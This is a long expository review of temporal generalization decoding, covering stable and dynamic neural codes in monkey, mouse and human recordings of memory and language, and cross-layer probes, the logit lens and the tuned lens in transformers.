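A pooled decoder can fail at one time even when some other fixed readout would work at every time. Suppose the class difference is +3 in neuron 1 and 0 in neuron 2 at two time points, and −1 in neuron 1 and +1 in neuron 2 at a third. A pooled decoder that uses the average class difference as its weights relies mostly on neuron 1, and its AUC at the third time is 0.29. Weights of 1 on neuron 1 and 3 on neuron 2 would have given AUCs of 0.75 at the first two times and 0.67 at the third. Before concluding that no fixed readout exists, the researcher should refit the decoder with more emphasis on the times where it fails.

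Success is also ambiguous, because the decoder may have found a stable part of the population pattern or only added up unrelated patterns. Researchers can distinguish these by leaving a block of times out of the training and testing the decoder there. With ten time points, a decoder trained on nine would have an AUC of 0.72 at the tenth in the example with a stable part, but would be at chance if the patterns were perpendicular. This matters for a brain because a readout that sums unrelated patterns must be trained on every one, including those that appear only in unusually long delays.

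### A stable subspace in the prefrontal cortex

Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2017) looked for a shared part of this kind in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They analyzed hundreds of lateral prefrontal neurons from monkeys doing two tasks. In one, the monkeys remembered a location and then looked at it. In the other, they felt two vibrations separated by a delay and compared their frequencies. Many neurons' firing rates changed considerably during the delay.

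For each stimulus, the researchers averaged every neuron's activity over the delay. They then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these averages varied most between stimuli. These directions defined a subspace. When they projected the activity at each moment onto it, the stimuli kept much the same arrangement during the cue and the delay. Decoders restricted to this subspace also transferred better across time than those restricted to subspaces optimized for single moments.

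Averaging over the delay favors stable directions. That is reasonable for testing whether any exist, but finding them doesn't imply that most of the code is stable. In the first example above, the same procedure would recover the stable part, which has length 1, even though the part that moves has length 2.

Murray and colleagues also ran their analysis on models of memory circuits. Three earlier models didn't reproduce the combination of a stable subspace and single neurons whose activity changes. A linear network reproduced it when its connections kept the remembered stimulus stable along some directions while activity changed along others.

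Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, criticize the model for having the stimulus push activity largely in the direction in which the memory will later persist. High correlations between cue and delay activity partly motivated that choice, but Stroud and colleagues think these mostly reflect neurons' overall firing rates, the effect that Cavanagh and colleagues had to remove before the reversed tuning appeared. This is a serious objection to a readout that covers both the cue and the delay. It has little bearing on stability within the delay, and Stroud and colleagues also found stability late in the delay.

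### Networks that compensate for their own changes

A circuit can keep a readout constant while its neurons change, as Druckmann and Chklovskii (2012), in *Neuronal Circuits Underlying Persistent Representations Despite Time Varying Activity*, showed mathematically. They give each neuron *i* a feature vector *d*ᵢ, which describes what its activity *a*ᵢ contributes to the represented stimulus:

*s* = ∑ *d*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

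If there are more neurons than stimulus dimensions, some changes in activity cancel out in this sum. Those changes make up the readout's null space. To confine all changes to the null space, the network's connections must satisfy

*d*ᵢ = ∑ *d*ⱼ*L*ⱼᵢ

where *L*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and the sum runs over all *j*. As one neuron's activity decays, its output then drives others just enough to replace the contribution it is losing.

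Two neurons with the same feature vector satisfy this rule if each excites the other with a strength of 1. Suppose the content initially changes the firing rate of neuron 1 by 10 spikes per second and doesn't affect neuron 2, and each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The difference spreads until it is 5 in both neurons. Their sum differs by 10 throughout, so a readout of the sum has a constant AUC of 0.69. A decoder trained at the start uses only neuron 1, and its AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.64. The matrix would show a changing code, although the circuit still represents the same stimulus.

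Druckmann and Chklovskii simulated a small network whose activity oscillated for more than 30 times the neurons' time constant while the represented stimulus stayed fixed. In a larger network, some neurons' activity ramped up, some ramped down and some stayed level, as in prefrontal recordings. When the researchers kept the connections as sparse as possible, pairs of neurons connected in both directions were nearly five times as common as chance would predict, compared with about four times in recordings from cortex. This similarity is indirect support at best, because other wiring rules could also favor such pairs.

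On this view, a changing code is a side effect of having more neurons than the stimulus requires, and need not serve a purpose. The theory predicts that during a delay, activity should not change along the directions that carry the represented stimulus. This can be tested, but recording only some of the neurons blurs the distinction between those directions and the others. The connections also have to be finely tuned, and errors in their strength shorten the memory.

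The same idea could apply over much longer periods. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses neurons in the posterior parietal cortex whose relationship to behavior kept changing over many days while the animals repeated the same virtual navigation task. A fixed readout could still work if this drift stayed in its null space.

### Starting far from where the memory ends

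Stroud and colleagues think the early change is useful. They asked what input best stores a memory in an attractor network, where activity settles into one of several self-sustaining patterns. They trained networks of 50 neurons to remember one of six cues. They also optimized the activity at the start of the delay, with a limit on its strength, to make the cue as easy as possible to decode at the end.

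In networks constrained to have equally strong connections in both directions between each pair of neurons, the best starting pattern closely resembled the final one, and decoders transferred well across the whole delay. Without that constraint, which real cortex is unlikely to obey, the best starting pattern was nearly perpendicular to the final one, and decoders transferred poorly between early and late times. Starting these unconstrained networks along the directions of their final patterns worsened their memory performance.

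A network of two neurons shows how a fixed readout can work while the population pattern changes. Suppose neuron 1 holds its activity indefinitely, while neuron 2's activity decays but drives neuron 1 through a connection of strength 3. One unit of input to neuron 1 leaves one unit there, while one unit to neuron 2 eventually leaves three units in neuron 1. The input of length 1 that eventually leaves the most activity in neuron 1 gives neuron 2 three times as much as neuron 1, and it leaves 3.16 units. The activity pattern starts 72 degrees away from neuron 1's axis and ends on it. Putting all the input into neuron 1 gives a stronger signal there only for about the first quarter of neuron 2's time constant, so it is better if the information is needed immediately.

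Stroud and colleagues call the best input direction the "most amplifying mode". They prove it is optimal for linear networks after a sufficiently long delay, and simulations of nonlinear networks gave similar results. In large networks without the symmetry constraint, this mode becomes increasingly perpendicular to the direction that persists.

A generalization matrix can't confirm this theory, because inputs in a random direction produce the same picture of early change followed by stability. The researchers used recordings from two monkeys (438 and 625 neurons) remembering one of six locations. Decoders trained and tested at the same time were nearly perfect during the cue and the delay, but a decoder trained late in the delay was near chance during the cue and improved over the first second of the delay. To test the theory, the researchers fitted a 20-dimensional linear network to the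 first second after cue onset and calculated how much of the difference between cues lay along the network's most amplifying quarter of directions and how much along its most persistent quarter.

The amplifying share was high at first and then fell, while the persistent share started at chance and rose. A random input would not produce the high initial amplifying share, and it did not appear in time-shuffled data or in data from late in the delay. This is good evidence for the theory, though it depends on how well a linear network describes the recordings. The match was also imperfect, because the persistent share rose more slowly than the amplifying share fell, and early in the delay the two together accounted for less than half of the variance. The activity seems to have passed through intermediate directions that the models lacked.

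The most instructive result for interpreting a matrix came from networks trained to do the whole task. Stroud and colleagues varied only the period in which the cue had to be readable:

| When the network had to make the cue readable | Resulting code |
|---|---|
| From cue onset onward | Stable throughout |
| Only after the signal to respond | Largely a sequence of changing patterns |
| From shortly before the signal to respond | Changing early, stable late in the delay |

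Only the last kind of network resembled the monkey recordings, which suggests that an early change in the code may simply mean that the memory is not yet being used by other areas. The theory still allows a fixed readout. In the two-neuron network, the sum of the two activities separates the contents throughout. But a downstream area that uses the memory only after the delay would gain little from reading that sum, because neuron 1 alone gives a cleaner signal by then.

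Another explanation is that the code changes as the brain translates the remembered location into a planned eye movement. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* found that the same lateral prefrontal neurons carry these two kinds of information in largely independent subspaces, and that both subspaces carry less information on error trials. Stroud and colleagues reply that the code also changes early in tasks where the animal can't yet know the correct response. The two explanations are compatible, and translation may account for some of the change in tasks with a known target.

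### Rotation as protection from new input

A memory may also have to persist while the animal perceives something new. *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, by Libby and Buschman, studied this by recording a total of 522 neurons in the auditory cortex of seven mice. Each day for four days, the mice heard 1,500 sequences of four chords. Each sequence began with chords A and B, usually followed by C, or with chords X and Y, usually followed by C*. In a fifth of the sequences, the third chord was the one that usually followed the other pair.

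They trained one decoder to tell A from X while that chord was playing, and another to tell C from C*. On the first day, the two decoders' axes were nearly perpendicular, at 94 degrees. By the fourth day, the angle had dropped to 77 degrees, so the neural activity for the expected chords had become more alike. This similarity may help the brain predict the next chord, but it also causes interference. When C* unexpectedly followed A, the first decoder's output switched to X.

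A third decoder, trained during the third chord to classify which pair had come before, could still recover the memory of A, even after an unexpected chord. Its axis was at 94 degrees to the one separating C from C*, and it barely responded to A and X themselves while they were playing. About 40 percent of all neurons were "stable" and kept their preference between A and X, while another 13 percent were "switching" neurons that reversed it.

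An example with one stable neuron and one switching neuron shows how the rotation could help. Suppose A raises the activity of both neurons by 1. By the time of the third chord, A's trace is +1 in the stable neuron and −1 in the switching neuron. C then raises both neurons by 1, and C* lowers both by 1. The stable neuron alone is a fixed readout for A that works as long as nothing new arrives. After C*, it is at 1 − 1 = 0, and A can no longer be read from it. The stable neuron's activity minus the switching neuron's is 2 whether or not C* arrives. The example exaggerates the interference in the mice, where the axes overlapped much less, but it shows that a readout can work throughout a quiet delay and still fail when a new stimulus appears.

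In Quanta Magazine's *The Brain ‘Rotates’ Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), Buschman compares rotating a memory to turning a full page sideways to write in the margins. He also says that both sides of the debate over persistent and dynamic codes were right, because stable neurons provide the persistence and switching neurons provide the change. In his and Libby's models, this arrangement needs fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

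The evidence for the rotation is stronger than the evidence for its purpose. The mice listened passively and never had to report what they remembered, so their behavior can't show whether they used the protected memory. A was always followed by B, and X by Y, so the later pattern could partly be a trace of the second chord. The size of the rotation is also uncertain. If all selective neurons contributed equally, a ratio of 40 to 13 would give a cosine of about 0.5, or a rotation of 60 degrees. Noise pushes measured angles toward 90 degrees, which could explain some of the difference between this estimate and the measured angle.

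Networks can also protect a memory without changing its code. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues hand-built four networks that could remember a direction despite a distracting stimulus. In one, a gate shut out new input once a memory was in place. In another, the connections that maintained the memory were much stronger than those carrying new input. Neurons in both networks kept their preferred directions throughout. The other two networks relied on neurons that changed their preferred directions, either at random or by exactly 180 degrees.

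The researchers compared these networks with recordings from the medial superior temporal area of macaques, which processes visual motion. Between the cue and the delay, many neurons there either kept their preferred direction or reversed it. A network that combined gating with reversal matched the activity best. Behavior in a separate experiment also supported gating. Monkeys made more errors when the distractor was close to the remembered location, whereas reversal alone predicted more errors for distant distractors. Adding a gate corrected the prediction. Reversal may therefore be only part of the protection, and a memory could be protected even if the matrix were stable.

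Researchers also disagree about how people protect memories from distraction. *Distracted but not defeated* (Wennberg, Adam and Serences, 2025) describes one proposal that the code changes within early visual areas, as in the mice, and another that other brain areas take over the memory.

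## Magnetic, electrical and implanted-electrode recordings from people

Most of the evidence from people comes from MEG and EEG, whose sensors mix signals from many brain areas. A diagonal band in the matrix can therefore mean something different in MEG and EEG than in recordings of single neurons.

Suppose every area *k* produces its own fixed pattern *g*ₖ across the sensors, and the content changes the strength of that area's signal by *s*ₖ(*t*). The class difference at the sensors is then

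δ(*t*) = ∑ *s*ₖ(*t*)*g*ₖ

If one area carries the content at 100 milliseconds and another at 200, the class difference changes direction even though neither area has changed its code. The matrix then shows a diagonal band because the content has moved between areas. Conversely, different neurons in the same small area can carry the content at different times without changing *g*ₖ, and the matrix then shows a square even though the code has changed.

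Because sensors mix signals from different areas, areas that join or leave can also produce a reversed code and below-chance transfer, even though neurons that only join or leave can't. Currents in facing walls of a cortical fold point in opposite directions, so their patterns at the sensors can partly cancel. If the whitened patterns of two areas are 120 degrees apart and the matched d′ is 1.5, a decoder trained while the first area carries the content has an AUC of 0.30 after the second takes over.

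Researchers can estimate each brain area's activity from sensors outside the head, but many arrangements of currents produce the same measurements, so the estimates depend on assumptions about the brain. Electrodes implanted in the brain avoid this problem, but few people have them.

### An unexpected sound and an unexpected sequence

*Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, by King and colleagues, contains one of the clearest contrasts between a diagonal and a square. Nine volunteers listened to groups of five sounds while 306 magnetic sensors recorded their brain activity. The fifth sound in each group either matched the first four, which were identical, or differed from them. In one type of block, 80 percent of the groups ended with a different sound, so five identical sounds were the surprise. In the other, the proportions were reversed.

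This design separates two kinds of surprise. A local surprise is a fifth sound that differs from the four before it. A global surprise is a five-sound group that is rare in its block, whether or not its last sound differs. Each comparison used trials from both types of block, so a decoder of global surprise could not succeed just by detecting a different fifth sound.

The researchers had predicted different dynamics for local and global surprises. On one theory, a local surprise produces an error signal that passes through a series of areas until the brain has explained the sound. A global surprise should instead update working memory, which requires sustained activity.

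| | Local surprise | Global surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Matched decoding | For about 400 ms, with a peak AUC of 0.70 at 120 ms | From about 150 to 700 ms, with an AUC of 0.66 at 350 ms |
| Transfer | About 100 ms per decoder on average | Across nearly the whole period |
| Shape | Diagonal band, with an early reversal | Nearly a square, with slight changes before 350 ms |

Both results come from the same people, sensors and processing, so a general blurring of the recordings can't explain the difference between them. Variation in timing could still have widened the later response more than the earlier one. The meaning of the square is also uncertain because the decoder detected that a group was rare, not which group it was. The lasting pattern could therefore reflect memory, a process of updating memory, or heightened alertness after a surprise. King and colleagues leave open whether it is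 the content of working memory or an updating process.

The early reversal complicates the simple account of a chain. A decoder trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.71 at that moment but only 0.34 at 200 milliseconds, so it systematically misclassified standard sounds as surprising. The sensors can't distinguish between two possible explanations. An area may first become active and then be inhibited, or currents in the same area may flow one way as an error signal travels up to higher areas, then the other way as those areas send back a correction.

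The reversal was probably only partial. The researchers point out that the reversed score was weaker than the original, but a weaker signal at 200 milliseconds would have the same effect. Their better argument is that matched decoders stayed above chance throughout the interval, whereas a single pattern that changed sign would have had to pass through zero. They conclude that only the period from 150 to 450 milliseconds clearly fits a chain.

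### Actions, and the moment a picture disappears

A similar change from brief to longer-lasting patterns can occur within the response to one stimulus. Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio (2016), in *A fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system*, showed ten volunteers two-second videos of people running, walking, jumping, eating or drinking, with each action filmed from the front and from the side. Decoders could identify the action from MEG signals starting about 250 milliseconds after a video began.

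Between 200 and 400 milliseconds, each decoder generalized only within a window of 50 to 100 milliseconds. Later, the window grew to about 300 milliseconds. Isik and colleagues averaged the signals over 100 milliseconds, so the early patterns may have been briefer than they appear, but averaging alone can't produce the later window. Variation in timing might contribute to it, because the clips began at random points in the movement.

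The matrix looked much the same when the researchers trained decoders on one camera angle and tested them on the other. The changing patterns therefore carried information about the action that did not depend on one view. Eye movements probably do not explain the early results, because gaze did not differ significantly between actions until after 600 milliseconds, and the same type of decoder failed when given eye position instead of MEG signals.

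The end of a stimulus produces a response of its own. Carlson, Tovar and colleagues, in *Representational dynamics of object vision*, found that decoders trained on the response to a picture's appearance could perform below chance after it disappeared. This seems to suggest that the brain reverses its code for the object, but there is a simpler possibility. Let *r*(*t*) be the class difference that a picture would produce if it appeared at time 0 and stayed. If the brain's response were linear, a picture shown for a duration *T* would produce

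δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − *T*)

because removing the picture is the same as adding its negative. If *r* is a brief response that has faded by the time the picture disappears, then the class difference 100 milliseconds after the disappearance is exactly the opposite of the one 100 milliseconds after the appearance. A decoder with an AUC of 0.86 at the first moment would have an AUC of 0.14 at the second. Real brains are not linear, so the reversal should be less exact, but any system that responds mainly to change will tend to behave this way.

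Several other explanations are plausible. Neurons that responded strongly to the picture may fall below their resting activity when it disappears, as happens with afterimages. Activity may pass to a second area whose sensor pattern partly opposes that of the first. A high-pass filter can leave a reversed trace after a lasting response, and rhythmic activity can reverse the pattern periodically. A true reversal is also possible, since Cavanagh and colleagues found one in prefrontal neurons after a cue.

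Showing pictures for different lengths of time would narrow down the possible causes of the reversal. A reversal caused by a rhythm that starts with the picture should always occur at the same delay after the picture appears, while one caused by a response to the picture disappearing should shift with the time of disappearance. A filter artifact would also shift, but it should weaken or vanish when researchers process the same data without the filter.

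### Keeping successive items apart

A changing code has mostly been a complication so far, but it may be useful in language, because the brain has to keep processing one sound while others arrive.

Suppose the brain's response to each speech sound lasts long enough to overlap with the next two, and each sound is either voiced, like *b* (+1), or unvoiced, like *p* (−1). If the code is stable, all three sounds add to the same axis. A total of +1 then shows that two were voiced, but not which two. Even without noise, and with voiced and unvoiced sounds equally likely and in random order, a decoder reading this axis would have an AUC of only 0.81 for each sound. If each sound's pattern instead moves to a new perpendicular axis whenever another sound arrives, a decoder can read all three sounds perfectly. The axis each sound is on also shows how long ago it occurred, which preserves the order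 of the sounds.

A readout that works equally well at every moment after a sound would be a disadvantage here, because it would respond to old and new sounds alike. This is not a problem for a memory held through an empty delay, because nothing new arrives to be confused with it.

Rapid streams of pictures provide a direct demonstration. Marti and Dehaene (2017), in *Discrete and continuous mechanisms of temporal selection in rapid visual streams*, trained decoders on MEG recordings of 15 people who saw pictures of faces, places, objects and body parts one at a time. They then applied these decoders to streams in which a new picture appeared every 116 milliseconds. At 1,190 milliseconds into a stream, decoders trained on different stages of processing could read three different pictures:

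| Picture in the stream | Decoders that could read it, by training time after picture onset |
|---|---|
| Ninth | 80–200 ms |
| Eighth | 150–250 ms |
| Seventh | 270–330 ms |

The decoders were trained on isolated pictures, so they could not have learned regularities in the order of the stream. The stages also changed with the task. After an isolated picture, decoders trained later than about 300 milliseconds kept working until the end of the recording, and one trained at 170 milliseconds failed for a while and then worked again from 320 milliseconds onward. The streams lacked this second, lasting phase. A late stable pattern may therefore depend on the brain having time to continue processing a picture.

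### Listening to stories

In *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025) looked for such moving patterns at every level of language. They recorded MEG from 21 native English speakers listening to two hours of stories. After removing activity explained by the loudness and pitch of the speech, they decoded 54 features in six groups, from the properties of speech sounds to the meaning of words in context.

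All six groups were decodable, and all showed some change of pattern. For five of them, the researchers give both the time during which the content was decodable and the average time over which a decoder transferred:

| Features | Decodable for | One decoder transferred for |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic (properties of speech sounds) | 184 ms | 64 ms |
| Word form | 752 ms | 384 ms |
| Lexical–syntactic (such as whether a word is a noun) | 536 ms | 224 ms |
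| Syntactic operation (such as how many phrases a word closes) | 1,392 ms | 720 ms |
| Syntactic state (such as depth in the sentence's structure) | 1,250 ms | 1,600 ms |

The phonetic result fits the theory well. Words in the stories lasted 293 milliseconds on average and had between three and four phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, so a new phoneme arrived about every 80 milliseconds. A phonetic decoder that works for 64 milliseconds has largely stopped working by the time the next phoneme arrives. But word-form decoders transferred for longer than the average word lasted, so neighboring words must still share part of their pattern.

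Gwilliams and colleagues propose that patterns change more slowly at higher levels of language, which they call hierarchical dynamic coding. The broad trend supports this, although word-form decoders transferred for longer than lexical–syntactic ones. The last row of the table is unreliable because a word's depth in the sentence is usually close to that of the next word, so a decoder can appear to still detect the first word's depth when it is detecting the second's. In the researchers' simulation, even a brief response to this feature looked long-lasting, and they advise caution about it. In the other four rows, a decoder transferred for roughly a third to a half of the time its content was decodable. Higher levels thus have longer-lasting patterns mainly because their content lasts longer.

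The researchers tested whether a moving pattern prevents interference by simulating a feature that alternated between +1 and −1 from word to word. When the pattern was stable and the words came at the real pace of the stories, neighboring words canceled each other out and the feature could not be recovered. It could be recovered when two seconds of silence separated the words, or when the words kept their original pace but the pattern moved across the sensors. This confirms that a moving code can prevent interference, but not that the brain needs one for every feature, because a feature that always alternates is the worst case for a stable code.

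The changing patterns have two other possible explanations, which Gwilliams and colleagues raise as open questions. The content could travel between areas that each have a stable code, as in the formula for sensor mixing. Or the information itself could change, for example from an early guess about a word to a later interpretation, with both versions related closely enough to the same feature for decoders to succeed. The Transmitter's *Shifting neural code powers speech comprehension* describes a related study that used electrodes on the surface of the brain. Activity within the superior temporal gyrus, an area important for hearing, kept changing during each word, which movement between distant areas can't explain. But a word's sounds, stress and identity became available one after another, so the information changed as well.

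### Typing sentences and the shifted test

Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, studied how people produce language. Moving the face and mouth disturbs MEG and EEG recordings, so they asked 35 skilled typists to read a Spanish sentence, remember it for 1.5 seconds and type it without seeing the letters on the screen. They recorded 20 of the typists with MEG and 20 with EEG, including five with both.

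The decoders had to recover letters, syllables, words and context. For the last three, the targets were lists of numbers from language software, which gives similar lists to similar items. The context of each word came from the eighth layer of GPT-2, an early text-generating transformer, after it had processed the sentence up to that word. With MEG, the results were:

| Content | Average time to type one | Decodable for | Decoder trained at onset transferred for |
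|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 103 ms (key held down) | 1.1 s | 280 ms |
| Syllable | 297 ms | 1.4 s | 320 ms |
| Word | 799 ms | 2.8 s | 360 ms |
| Context | – | 3 s | 780 ms |

Transfer time here is how long the decoder's score stays at or above half its peak. Context became decodable first, followed by words, syllables and letters, as expected if people plan a sentence from the top down. EEG gave similar but much noisier results.

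Up to five successive letters were decodable from a single moment of MEG. To find out how the brain keeps them apart, Zhang and colleagues used a shifted version of temporal generalization:

1. Train a decoder to read the current letter at a time *t* relative to its key press.
2. Apply it at every other time, but score its output against the preceding or the following letter instead.
3. Make a separate matrix for each of these letters and compare where the decoder succeeds.

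Suppose a person presses a key every 150 milliseconds and the neural code for every letter goes through the same sequence of patterns. The preceding letter is always 150 milliseconds further along in that sequence than the current one. A decoder trained at the moment of a key press should read the preceding letter best 150 milliseconds before the current key press, the current letter at the press, and the following letter 150 milliseconds after it. Together, the temporal generalization matrices for these letters show parallel diagonal bands. If the code were stable, they would show overlapping blocks, and one decoder would respond to several letters at once.

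Spelling regularities are unlikely to explain the parallel bands that the researchers found for letters. Because *q* is nearly always followed by *u*, a decoder that detects *q* can also score above chance on the next letter, but it would do so at the same time as it detects the *q*. This would add a faint copy on top of the main band, not a second band beside it.

The separation between letters was incomplete, though. A letter decoder transferred for almost as long as it took to type a whole syllable, so it must have responded to neighboring letters too. The researchers also acknowledge that the letter patterns may reflect finger movements on the keyboard instead of the letters themselves.

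The long transfer for context is harder to interpret. The contexts of two neighboring words share nearly all their text, so their targets are probably similar, and a decoder could seem to transfer because it is decoding the next word's context. The researchers also removed frequencies below 0.5 Hz, which suppresses any pattern lasting several seconds, so a perfectly stable context code would have been hard to detect.

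### A changing code within a few millimeters of cortex

In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used recordings that largely avoid sensor mixing. Two people who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) each had four implants in brain areas involved in speech. Each implant had 64 electrodes in a square 3.2 millimeters wide and detected spikes from single neurons or small groups of neurons. The participants read sentences on a screen and tried to say them, with or without using their voice. Together they attempted about 20,400 sentences containing 394,000 phonemes.

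Decoders read phonemes, syllables and words, and the same small patches carried all three. The matrices had a diagonal shape:

| Content | Average length of one item | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme | 326 ms | 1.03 s |
| Syllable | 518 ms | 1.64 s |
| Word | 618 ms | 2.45 s |

The diagonal also appeared in each of the eight implants separately. Six were in the motor cortex, where decoding was strong enough to make this good evidence that a code can change within a single small patch of cortex. So diagonal matrices in language can't be explained only by content moving between distant areas. The evidence from the other two implants, in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, is less convincing. Decoding there was weak, and the researchers outlined the matrix cells with the highest scores relative to the rest of the same matrix, a method that outlines some cells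 even when all scores are low.

The shifted test again gave parallel bands for the preceding, current and following items. Gadonneix and colleagues conclude that the moving code allows the brain to represent successive items without interference, but their transfer times suggest a weaker conclusion. An average decoder worked for as long as it took to produce three or four items, so neighboring items must have shared much of their pattern, though the shift between bands would still help to distinguish them.

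The timings are also approximate. Because the participants' speech was unintelligible, the researchers used a model trained to recognize phonemes in the neural recordings to estimate when each one occurred. Errors in these estimates would blur the matrix and make patterns look longer-lasting. The estimates also come from the same recordings as the decoding, so activity that the model recognized easily could influence the estimated onset of a phoneme. Measuring mouth movements directly would provide an independent check.

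In each of the three language studies, the smallest units had the shortest transfer times and one of the larger units had the longest. The times are not directly comparable across studies, because each study used a different definition of transfer time and aligned the recordings differently.

All three groups compare the moving code to the way transformers keep track of word order. A transformer can add a vector to each token that depends on its position, or rotate some of its internal vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the same word is represented differently at different positions. Gwilliams and colleagues suggest testing how close the similarity is. For now it is an analogy, because a moving neural pattern could keep words distinct without following the same mathematical rule.

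### Transfer and memory in older adults

If a stable code helps people remember, people whose decoders transfer better across time should also perform better on memory tasks. *Linking Cognitive Integrity to Working Memory Dynamics in the Aging Human Brain*, by Monov and colleagues, tested this in 39 older adults with usable MEG recordings. Seventeen were healthy, 16 had mild cognitive impairment (which raises the risk of dementia), and six had no clear diagnosis. Participants saw a checkerboard patch at one of 12 locations and, after 1, 3 or 9 seconds, judged whether a second patch was in the same place.

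The researchers decoded the remembered location from the power of brain rhythms between 5 and 35 Hz. Rhythmic reversals don't affect this power. They added up all the off-diagonal scores from the first second of the delay. People with a higher sum in the dorsal visual cortex, which helps represent where things are, made fewer errors. They also had less random error in remembering the location and making their decision, as estimated from a model of their choices.

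The analysis used overlapping 0.4-second windows, which could by themselves make a decoder trained at one time work at a nearby time. The researchers therefore repeated it using only training and test times at least half a second apart, and the relationship remained. They found no evidence that the code changed during this part of the delay, although it did change while the patch was visible.

The correlation was significant in the healthy adults but not in those with mild cognitive impairment. However, the two correlations did not differ significantly, and neither did the groups' average transfer. The data therefore don't show that cognitive impairment makes the memory code less stable.

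Nor does the overall correlation isolate stability from signal strength. Since transferred d′ equals the matched d′ times the cosine, two people can have the same transfer for different reasons:

| | Matched d′ | Angle between class differences | Transferred d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.5 | 60° | 0.75 |
| Person 2 | 0.75 | 0° | 0.75 |

A sum of off-diagonal scores would not distinguish Person 2, whose code is perfectly stable, from Person 1, whose code is not. The sum would also be higher in anyone with a clearer location signal. This matters because Monov and colleagues found that matched decoding, averaged over the whole cortex, also predicted accuracy. Dividing each person's transfer by their noise ceiling would measure stability better, though the ceiling would be uncertain with as few as 80 usable trials per person.

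Even a well-corrected correlation could have other causes. More alert people might both remember better and produce clearer recordings. Eye movements could contribute too, since gaze also revealed the remembered location. Comparing good and bad trials within the same person would rule out lasting differences between people, such as age or head shape, but alertness and gaze would still vary from trial to trial.

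## Testing a transformer probe on layers it was not trained on

In a transformer, layers can take the place of the moments in a trial. The researcher runs a set of texts through the model and stores the residual-stream vector after every layer at one token position. They then train a probe on each layer and test it on all the others. The rows of the matrix are the training layers and the columns are the test layers.

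Transformer activations avoid some problems of brain recordings, because nobody filters or smooths them and every text passes through the same number of layers. The "noise" in a probe's score comes from differences between texts, and layers share much of this noise because the residual stream carries much of each vector forward. A text used for training at one layer therefore has to stay out of the test set at every other layer.

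The comparison with time is looser in another way. A brain area has much the same connections from one second to the next, whereas each transformer layer has its own weights, and nothing forces layer 20 to use the directions that layer 10 used. What favors persistence is addition. Since every layer adds its update to the stream, the class difference at a later layer equals the earlier one plus whatever the layers in between contributed:

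δ(later layer) = δ(earlier layer) + class differences of the updates in between

Suppose the class difference at layer 10 has length 1.5, the next ten layers add a perpendicular component of length 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on every axis at both layers. The class difference at layer 20 then has length 2.5 and has turned 53 degrees from its direction at layer 10.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | d′ | AUC |
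|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | Layer 10 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Layer 10 | Layer 20 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Layer 20 | Layer 20 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| Layer 20 | Layer 10 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

The early probe performs just as well on the deeper layer because the component it relies on is still there. The late probe does worse on the early layer because it puts most of its weight on an axis that no layer has written to yet. Real layers can also erase content by adding its opposite, or reverse it by adding twice its opposite.

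Vectors also get longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this in several language models. The model can still use the longer vectors because its layers typically rescale them to a standard size first, a step called normalization. A probe applied to the raw vector skips this step. If all the vectors at a later layer are three times larger, the scores for both contents can land above the old threshold, as they did for the neuron whose firing rose for both contents, while the AUC stays the same.

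### The model's own output map as a decoder

Every language model contains a decoder trained on its last layer. The unembedding matrix, *W*, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token the model predicts next. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied this matrix to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. The logit lens fills in one row of a generalization matrix, because it tests the last layer's decoder on all the layers before it.

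Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what the method assumes. With *h* for the vector at some layer, the model's actual output is

logits = LayerNorm(*h* + all later updates) *W*

where LayerNorm is the normalization step. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm(*h*) *W*

This works reasonably well for GPT-2, whose predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily across layers. It fails in other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

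A failed logit lens is as ambiguous as any other failed transfer. The model may not have worked out its prediction by that layer, or the prediction may be there in a form that the output map cannot use. Belrose and colleagues found two signs of the second problem. First, the later updates are not zero on average, so leaving them out systematically shifts the scores for some tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. Second, the covariance of the activations, which describes the directions in which they vary most, drifts with depth.

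### Translators and the transfer penalty

Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a translator, which consists of a matrix *A* and a vector *b*:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

The vector makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix converts the layer's activations into the form the last layer uses. The unembedding matrix stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues trained each translator to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, without using the correct token as a target. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens at nearly every depth, so much of the eventual prediction is present in earlier layers in a different form.

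They then built the equivalent of a generalization matrix for translators. They applied the translator trained on each layer of Pythia 12B to every other layer and recorded how much its prediction error rose (the transfer penalty). The penalty was small overall and smallest between neighboring layers. Across pairs of layers, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of their covariance matrices, so translators tended to transfer worse between layers whose activity was spread out more differently.

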